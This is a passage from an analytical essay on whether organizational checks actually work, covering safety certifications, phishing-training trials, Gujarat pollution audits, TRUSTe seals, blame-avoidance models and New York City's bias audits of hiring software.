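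A hospital can want both better results and a better reputation, so a division between practical early adopters and conformist late adopters is probably too simple. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, also studied quality programs in US hospitals and argued that economic and social considerations interact for both groups.

The timing of adoption is an even weaker clue when the seller controls it, as Turnitin did when it added its AI detector to a product that universities already used.

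### Do safety certificates identify safer workplaces?

OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work, took effect in 1999 and became the basis for the current standard, ISO 45001. To get a certificate, a company had to put certain processes and procedures in place but did not have to reach a particular injury rate. Certificates of this type involve an audit every year and a full recertification every three years, according to Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021). Power criticized audits of this kind, which would suggest that the certificates are worth little.

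*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data for individual workplaces. It found that workplaces certified to a safety management standard already had fewer injuries than comparable ones before they were certified. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore have attributed this existing difference to certification.

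To avoid this, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certified workplaces had 20 percent fewer injuries and illnesses than expected from the change in the uncertified group. For example, if both groups started with 10 cases a year and the uncertified group fell to 9, the certified group would fall to 7.2. The estimated reduction was 24 percent for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to *Prioritizing people*, a report by BSI, which sells such certificates. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved after certification at 211 US manufacturers.

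A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), was much less favorable. It used a national survey in which managers of 5,147 companies reported accidents over the previous two years. The table shows the average rates.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified companies | Uncertified companies |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
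| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and it favored the companies without a certificate. Certification was also more common in industries with more minor and serious accidents. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues took this as support for the legitimacy explanation that companies in dangerous industries face more pressure to look safe, and that many may adopt the standard mostly as a symbol.

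The Spanish survey covered each company only once, so it cannot show whether a company's accidents fell after certification. The result for deaths depends on very rare events, and the difference was significant in only one industry group, extraction and manufacturing. Certification explained at most 0.1 percent of the variation in accident rates, but it could still have had a useful effect, because accident rates vary widely for many other reasons. Certified companies had slightly but significantly fewer minor accidents after adjustment for industry and size.

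The survey also counted 37 percent of the companies as certified. This seems high for a sample in which more than a quarter of the companies had fewer than ten workers, so some managers may have been mistaken about their company's status.

The US study deserves more weight because it measured changes over time. It could still be wrong if something else, such as a new manager, led a workplace both to seek a certificate and to prevent injuries. But the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because companies in dangerous industries can be more eager to get certificates even if certified companies are safer than similar uncertified ones.

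This is good evidence that a check on procedures can be worth having, but it does little to support polygraph screening, because closing the gap between policy and practice improves safety only if the policy is a good one. A company that adopts a safety standard for show can start to take it seriously, fix hazards and prevent injuries. An agency that takes polygraph screening more seriously still has a test that cannot pick out a few spies among thousands of employees.

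### Legitimacy or an honest mistake?

An organization may keep an ineffective check because it wants legitimacy or because it sincerely believes the check works. A sincere believer should drop the check when good evidence turns up against it, even if outsiders still expect it, while an organization that wants legitimacy should drop it when outsiders stop expecting it, even if the evidence stays the same. Cases where only the evidence or only the expectation changes are therefore the most informative about an organization's motive.

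The Department of Energy seems to have responded to both evidence and political pressure, since it cut back its polygraph screening after the National Research Council's report but kept some because of Congress. TSA looks more like an organization seeking legitimacy, because it kept its behavior-detection program, SPOT, through years of GAO criticism and gave it up as a separate program only after Congress had withheld money. But some officials may have believed that behavior detection worked.

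Another clue to whether people believe in a check is how they act when they don't have to satisfy anyone else. The California administrators who defended their institutions' Turnitin licenses but didn't use the software in their own courses evidently didn't think they needed it there. Refusing to run a cheap, sound test of a check is also suspicious, because someone who believes in the check should expect it to pass.

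A large organization may not have a single motive for adopting a check. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure decoupled their policies from their practices in different ways and for different reasons. When local managers responded without coordination across the company, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Senior managers might adopt a check to please a regulator while the staff who run it believe in it. The reverse can also happen, as with the Baghdad policeman who knew his bomb detector was useless while his superiors kept defending it.

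## Protection from blame and liability

Looking properly run always helps an organization, but some checks are most useful to managers just after a disaster, when people ask what they did to prevent it. A manager who can say that a check missed the problem is usually safer than one who had no check, even if the check could not have caught anything.

*The Blame Game* (2011), by the political scientist Christopher Hood, examines how officials protect themselves from blame. According to a review by the politics professor Andrew Massey, Hood argues that avoiding blame often dominates the routines of public bodies. People tend to give possible losses more weight than equal gains, and when something goes wrong, the media, the public and politicians look for someone to blame. Officials may lose their careers if they fail to prevent an attack, but they may get no credit for preventing one because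 nobody knows it would have happened.

Officials can protect themselves from blame by making excuses, handing responsibility to someone else or choosing procedures that are easy to defend. A widely recognized safety check is easy to defend, and buying it from an outside company also gives managers someone else to blame.

### When a useless check pays

A small model shows how this can make a useless check worth buying. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses six quantities:

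- *p* is the chance of a visible failure in a given year, if nothing prevents it.
- *H* is the harm from a failure that the organization itself bears.
- *B0* is the cost of the blame if the organization had no check.
- *B1* is the cost of the blame if it had a check that missed the problem.
- *d* is the check's detection rate.
- *c* is the yearly cost of the check.

Without the check, the organization expects to lose p(H + B0) a year. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − d)(H + B1) + c, assuming that catching a problem prevents both the harm and the blame. The gain from adopting the check is the difference between the two:

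gain = p[(B0 − B1) + d(H + B1)] − c

Suppose an organization has a 1 percent chance of a failure each year and spends $200,000 a year on a check that detects nothing. If a failure occurred, blame would cost the organization $60 million without the check and $10 million with it. The check therefore reduces the expected cost of blame by $500,000 a year, for a net gain of $300,000. The harm from a failure doesn't affect this calculation because the check does nothing to prevent it.

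The table compares this check with some alternatives. All of them cost $200,000 a year, and the organization's share of the harm is $20 million.

| Check | Detection rate | Blame after a miss | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard check that detects nothing | 0% | $10 million | $300,000 |
| Same check, after public doubts | 0% | $40 million | $0 |
| Same check, widely known to be useless | 0% | $70 million | −$300,000 |
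| Standard check that catches half of problems | 50% | $10 million | $450,000 |
| Unfamiliar check that catches half of problems | 50% | $60 million | $200,000 |

The standard check, which catches nothing, is worth more to the organization than an unfamiliar one that catches half of all problems, because the unfamiliar one gives no protection from blame when it misses. Protection from blame also weakens the incentive to improve a check. Raising the standard check's detection rate from 0 to 50 percent is worth only $150,000 a year, but it would be worth $400,000 if a miss brought the full $60 million in blame.

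The model also leaves out harm to passengers, patients and other outsiders, unless they can make the organization pay for it. A useless check does not protect them. The manager who chooses the check may lose their job after a failure but does not personally pay the $200,000, so they may want a check that is not worth the money even to the organization.

In this example, the useless check pays only if it reduces the cost of blame by at least $20 million. If people know the check is useless, using it may look worse than doing nothing, in which case the organization is better off without it.

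### How US courts treat formal procedures

Lawsuits can show whether a procedure protects an organization regardless of how well it works. In employment discrimination cases, judges often have to decide what an employer intended. They cannot observe intent, but the employer can easily present a written policy.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for what they called judicial deference, in which a judge treats an employer's procedure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without seriously asking whether the procedure works. Deference became more common over the period. In the district courts, which hear cases first, it occurred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the sampled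 appeals court opinions, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes cases in which a flawed complaint procedure helped the employer in court. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told her to report harassment to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". In another case, an appeals court held it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless.

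Krieger and colleagues then found that an employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it, and about 70 percent lower for each one that a judge examined and found adequate. Employers therefore did almost as well when judges trusted a procedure as when they examined and approved it.

This does not prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy to justify the ruling. But the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also held when employers asked for a ruling without a trial, a stage at which judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. Krieger and colleagues concluded that many judges defer without noticing, because a formal procedure makes an employer seem rational and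 fair. They added that employers who read these opinions will learn that a weak procedure can protect them, whatever the judge's real reasons were.

The study supports the model's main assumption but does not measure the difference between *B0* and *B1*, because it compares cases by how judges treated employers' procedures, not by whether employers had them. The data also end in 1999.

### Phishing training at a hospital system

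In cybersecurity, researchers have measured both a safety check and its effect. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. Software blocks many of them, and employees are the last check on the rest. Many organizations therefore train staff to recognize phishing and send them fake phishing emails, which work like the covert tests at airports. Anyone who clicks on the link sees a training page.

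Ho, Mirian and colleagues write in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* that organizations run phishing training partly to protect themselves and partly to satisfy regulations and insurance guidelines. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends yearly training and monthly fake phishing emails for all medium and large healthcare organizations. Security frameworks favor actions that an inspector can verify, and it is much easier to verify that employees have completed a course than that they can spot a malicious email.

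Ho and colleagues analyzed a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large California hospital system. The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different messages. In four of the groups, employees who clicked saw a training page. Each of these groups got a different combination of format (a page of advice or an interactive exercise) and content (general or about the email they had just fallen for). Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

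On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of message affected the failure rate far more, as the results for five of the ten messages show.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
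| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |

This variation makes it easy to mistake a useless program for a successful one. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December would see clicks fall from about 31 percent to 2 percent, even if its employees had learned nothing. Only a control group that gets the same emails can rule this out.

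Employees closed the training page immediately in 37 to 51 percent of sessions, depending on the type of training, and completed only 24 percent of sessions. Many who avoided the early emails clicked on later ones. About 10 percent of employees clicked in the first month, but 56 percent had clicked at least once by the eighth.

The hospital system's yearly course did no better. Employees who had taken it within the past month were about as likely to click as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The course was compulsory, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. But if it taught a useful skill that faded with time, recent trainees should have clicked less often.

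Earlier trials were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun studied about 14,000 employees at another organization for 15 months. In the group offered voluntary training after a click, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training. But according to Ho and colleagues, employees did just as well if they only received emails warning of the consequences of failing another test. The training may therefore help mostly by reminding employees that phishing exists.

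### The case for keeping the training

Companies that sell training report much more favorable figures. KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* (2023) announced an analysis of more than 32 million users at over 60,000 customer organizations. Groups that ran frequent phishing tests were better at detecting the fake emails. But organizations that test their staff often may also take security more seriously in other ways, and their employees may have learned what a test email looks like. KnowBe4 also supplied the yearly course at UC San Diego Health.

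Scott Currie, the hospital system's security chief, has a better argument for training, which he still uses alongside technology. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), the system receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its defenses were 99.9 percent effective, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could get through, and employees would have to recognize them.

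Even a small improvement has some value at that volume. The average failure rate across the ten fake emails, weighted equally, was 13.8 percent in the control group and 12.0 percent in the trained groups. If 15,000 real phishing emails each reached one employee, and the employees behaved as they did in the trial, training would reduce the number of clicks from about 2,060 to 1,810 a month. Attackers would have 250 fewer chances, but a single click can start a serious breach. Currie's figures show that hospitals need a defense against the emails that get through, but they don't show that training is a good one.

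Defenders can also point out that employees who finished an interactive exercise were about 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than those who received the exercise but did not finish it. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who finished the page of advice showed no such advantage, which suggests that the exercise itself helped. It is unclear whether it would help people who are forced to finish it.

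The trial could also have understated the benefits of training. It did not measure whether trained employees reported suspicious emails faster, which can help a security team protect everyone else. The error message may have made some people in the control group more careful, which would make training look less useful than it is.

Even with these allowances, the measured benefit is too small to explain why nearly every large employer requires the training. Ariana Mirian, a co-author of the study, asked in an interview with KPBS (2025) whether the time and money should go to other defenses. Ho and colleagues suggest physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the real site.

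Protection from blame could explain the difference. Suppose, in the model above, that training prevents 10 percent of breaches, which is worth $30,000 a year to the organization, while the protection from blame is still worth $500,000. Without that protection, the training would cost more than it saved. A hospital that dropped the training and then suffered a breach would have to explain to patients, insurers and perhaps a court why it had ignored a federal recommendation. If it kept the training, it could show that the employee who clicked had taken the course.

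The evidence for this motive is indirect, however, and UC San Diego Health acted as though it wanted more than protection from blame. It created a control group, let outside researchers analyze the data and publish embarrassing results, and assured employees that failing a test would not affect their jobs. A University of California program to reduce insurance losses helped pay for the study of whether the training worked.

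### When a check gives no protection

A bad check may not protect an organization from liability if a court examines it. In the employment cases, the employee's odds of winning something were roughly 70 times as high when judges examined a procedure and found it inadequate. That figure is imprecise, but the effect was clearly large. In one case, a power company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. She won after the court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that the promotion would not have broken it anyway.

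But someone has to examine the procedure first. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 procedures per opinion without examining them, examined and approved 0.22, and examined and rejected 0.20, so they deferred twice as often as they rejected. An organization that suspects its check is useless also has a reason not to test it, since a future opponent could use a bad result against it in court.

Published research can change how much blame an organization faces for having no check, as well as for having a bad one. If everyone knew that phishing training did little, a hospital could defend dropping it by citing the trials. But an official recommendation can keep the blame for having no training high long after the evidence has changed, so a hospital that acted on the research before the regulator did would be taking a risk.

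Fear of blame can also be useful. According to Massey, Hood acknowledges that it discourages officials from bending rules that protect health and safety or prevent corruption. In the model, an organization that stands to lose a lot by having no check is more willing to adopt one, whether good or bad. This becomes a problem when a bad check protects the organization from blame as much as a good one does.

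Many officials probably adopt checks because they believe the checks work. Laboratory studies of phishing training had mostly found that it worked, often with volunteers who spent several minutes on the material, so a security manager who read them had good reason to buy it. Hood does not explain everything by blame, since politicians and managers also want credit for success. But blame can still be a cause when belief is sincere, because a manager who believes in a check has little reason to find out whether it works if a court or regulator accepts it without asking for results.

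## Audits whose terms the audited party sets

Courts and regulators that want more than an organization's word can require an independent audit. But in some cases the organization still decides whether to have an audit, chooses and pays the auditor, or decides which systems and data the auditor examines. Any of these choices can produce an audit that finds little, even when the auditor's methods are sound.

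### Choosing and paying the auditor

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited the plant several times a year, measured the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution regulator, which could close a plant that exceeded the limits. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who truthfully reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

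Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
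- Independent teams revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers also sent teams to plants under the old system to find out how honest its audits were. Auditors there reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, but the true figure was 59 percent. The audits therefore caught at most about 12 percent of the plants that were over the limit.

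The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit. Many of the auditors had probably adjusted their figures or made them up, because careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the difference came more from the system than from the auditors' skill or character.

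Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. That is a modest change, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the middle of the pollution rankings to the 42nd percentile if readings follow a bell curve. The state had not tightened its limits or raised its penalties, so plants apparently cleaned up because the regulator was now more likely to hear about violations.

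This is the best evidence available on what happens when the audited party controls the auditor, because plants were chosen at random to get the new system. Plants could not refuse an audit, and the state decided what the auditors had to measure. But all the changes were introduced together, so a regulator that copied only the random assignment of auditors, without the better fee or the back-checks, might get a smaller improvement.

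The old audits failed even though their instruments, unlike the polygraph, worked. An honest auditor could have used them to find most of the violations. Working instruments also made the audits easy to fix, because a second team could repeat a reading and catch a false one.

### Choosing whether to be certified

Many certificates are voluntary, so a bad organization can avoid a strict certifier. It may also be especially eager for a certificate from a lenient one, because it has more need to look trustworthy. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts the people its maker would least want to accept it.

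TRUSTe sold websites a seal to display to visitors, stating that the site met TRUSTe's privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with the seal to sites without it. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that downloaded sites' programs to look for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

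By this measure, 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without one. A visitor who knew nothing else about two sites would have been safer choosing the one without the seal.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 300 of 10,000 websites are untrustworthy. One in five untrustworthy sites applies for a seal, but only one in ten honest sites does, so the certifier gets 60 applications from untrustworthy sites and 970 from honest ones. It accepts all the honest applicants, and the table shows what happens if it rejects different shares of the untrustworthy ones.

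| Untrustworthy applicants rejected | Untrustworthy share of certified sites | Untrustworthy share of uncertified sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Half | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Three-quarters | 1.5% | 3.2% |

Untrustworthy sites are more likely to apply for certification, so a certifier can reject half of the untrustworthy applicants and visitors will still learn nothing from its seal. The certifier has to reject more than half of them before the seal becomes a sign of trustworthiness.

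Other evidence suggests that TRUSTe's checks were weak. In 2014 it settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

Edelman's comparison has limits. Large commercial sites may be more likely both to buy a seal and to send a lot of email, although the difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. TRUSTe could also object that its seal was about privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware. Edelman was also an adviser to SiteAdvisor. Finally, TRUSTe collected fees from the sites it certified, which gave it the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat, and the study cannot separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of which sites applied.

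Voluntary certificates don't always attract the worst applicants. Edelman found that sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a program of the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Safety certificates also attracted US workplaces that were already safer than similar ones.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software that helps employers choose among job applicants. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars an employer from screening people with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500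 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8.

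US agencies have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a warning level. Under their four-fifths rule, a group may be suffering discrimination if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. The 40 women in the example are just enough to meet this threshold, and with 39 the ratio would fall to 0.78. The rule is only a rule of thumb, so the ratio alone cannot establish whether an employer broke the law.

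The city's rules include a worked example of an audit. The table gives the results for four of its seven racial and ethnic groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

An audit must also report results for men and women and for combinations of sex and race, which makes 23 ratios in the city's example. Only one is below the warning level of 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so the figure means very little. But these women make up less than 1 percent of the applicants, and the rules let auditors leave out any group under 2 percent, so an auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio below the warning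 level. Excluding such small groups is statistically reasonable in a single audit, but doing it every year could leave the smallest groups with no published results.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city was relying on publicity to drive applicants away from biased employers and lead employers to demand fairer software.

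### Deciding whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different legal duties, depending on how much weight they say they give its scores, and outsiders cannot easily check whether what they say is true.

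For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, many of them auditors, and read the last round of public comments on the rules. Civil society groups had often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and it stayed. People who knew how the city had drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

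In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) then tried to find out how many employers were complying. In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

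The missing audits for about 95 percent of employers have several possible explanations, and not all of them involve breaking the law. An employer might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its software was exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have had an audit but kept the results private, or posted them where nobody could find them. Some employers may lawfully have posted no notice, because they are allowed to send notices directly to applicants instead.

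Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the team's letter, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody outside those companies can say how many.

The students' sample was not typical of the city because it consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, but a broader search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage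 job applications. The gap means that applicants rarely get to see an audit, but it does not measure how many companies are breaking the law, because much of that software may fall outside it.

### Deciding which results to publish

Employers have a practical reason to keep a bad audit secret. If the city counted one violation a day, at $1,500 a day, a year without a published audit would cost at most $547,500. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant win a discrimination suit that costs far more, whereas the procedures in the cases on protection from blame helped employers in court. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise employers to break the city's law and keep the evidence private.

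The published results look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues collected audits containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and it did not reply when the researchers asked why.

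Gerchick and colleagues report that 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the previous finding than it looks, because an audit contains many ratios. If each of 23 ratios had a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, and the chances were independent, about 41 percent of audits would have at least one. Audits with a low ratio are therefore common, and some employers publish them. This counts against the idea that employers hide every unfavorable result, but they may still hide the worst ones.

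The best test of whether employers are withholding results would be to compare published audits with unpublished ones, but only the auditors and their clients can do that. Until someone does, the strongest evidence of withholding is the auditors' accounts, which are plausible but come from a small group of people describing clients they cannot name.

### Deciding which data the auditor sees

An auditor needs to know applicants' race and sex to calculate impact ratios, and many applicants do not report them. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 percent lacked this information for some applicants. Several lacked it for far more applicants than they included in their calculations.

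The city's worked example leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown, enough to change the result substantially. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 44 to 27 percent, and the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected all of them, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Both extremes are unlikely, but the audit provides no way to rule them out.

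Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. The worst case shows that a passing ratio proves little, though it is a poor guide to how biased the tools are, since the missing people cannot all belong to every group at once.

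Auditors may use artificial "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and about 16 percent of the audit reports did so. One audit drew its applicants' scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Such an audit does not measure how the tool treats real people.

The rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool. This can help small employers, which have too few applicants for a meaningful audit of their own. But employers can set different cutoffs for the same software, and pooling hides the differences. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies seemed to share some results. Readers usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the company named on it.

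For tools that score people, the city's formula can miss bias even with perfect data. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, women advance at a third of the men's rate. An audit that followed the rules exactly would miss this, which makes it a clear case of means–ends decoupling.

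Auditors also often depend on others for their data. The law places its duties on employers, but the software vendor usually holds the information. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to complying with the law. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. The city gave so little guidance on choosing a sample that, as one auditor put it, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". That auditor said they would never do so, and there is no evidence of how often anyone does.

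In New York, the employer or vendor can also choose and pay its own auditor, a weakness that the experiment in Gujarat fixed. The auditor cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But some auditors had worked for their clients before, and some earned more from helping clients prepare for audits and new laws than from the audits themselves. To limit this kind of conflict of interest, US law bars a public company's financial auditors from selling it certain other services. Gerchick and colleagues noted that one auditor graded tools on whether they "passed", and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

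Employers in New York control the scope, the data and the choice of auditor, so the published audits cannot show which of these does the most harm. Scope probably has the largest effect on the number of audits, because an employer that declares itself exempt does not commission one.

### The city's own checks

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had also received few complaints.

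In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). That is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants rarely know whether software rejected them or whether the law covers that software. Some complaints may also never have reached the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and 75 percent did not reach the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The operators told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

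The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence, the data they used and where employers had posted the results. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, its review caught about 6 percent of them. Some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful, but nearly all of them would have to be for the department's review to have worked well.

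The choice of companies was another weakness. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The department therefore checked the employers that had complied most visibly. An employer that wrongly declared itself exempt, or hid a bad audit, could not have been on the lists.

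The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in tougher enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

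Without that search, the department is unlikely to find much evidence of widespread violations. Limited resources are a fair excuse for not investigating every employer in New York, but less so for not finding out why only two people complained, which would be cheap.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive investigations and to list their hiring tools. The department now has more money and staff, as well as a research division, so its earlier reasons for waiting for complaints are weaker.

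### The case for a first attempt

Supporters of the law can accept most of these criticisms and still say it was worth passing. No city had tried to regulate hiring software this way before. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

The law did create a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organizations that had carried them out, and several auditors said the work had led clients to keep better records or think harder about how they used AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody audits the people who replaced the software, and they may be just as biased or more so.

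The law also required employers to publish their audits, which is the only reason the researchers could show that some used random scores or omitted most applicants. Outsiders can't check a polygraph program this way because its results stay inside the agency. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data so that others can check it and add to it.

This is a good argument for publishing audits, but the record is less useful than it could be. The city keeps no central collection, and employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Researchers cannot use the record to tell whether hiring has become fairer, because nobody knows how many tools the law covers or how many bad audits stay private.

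Imperfect audits can also mislead people. When the law took effect, news reports said companies would have to prove that their hiring software was not racist or sexist, which the law has never required. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. An employer with an audit like that may feel less need to look for bias than one with no audit.

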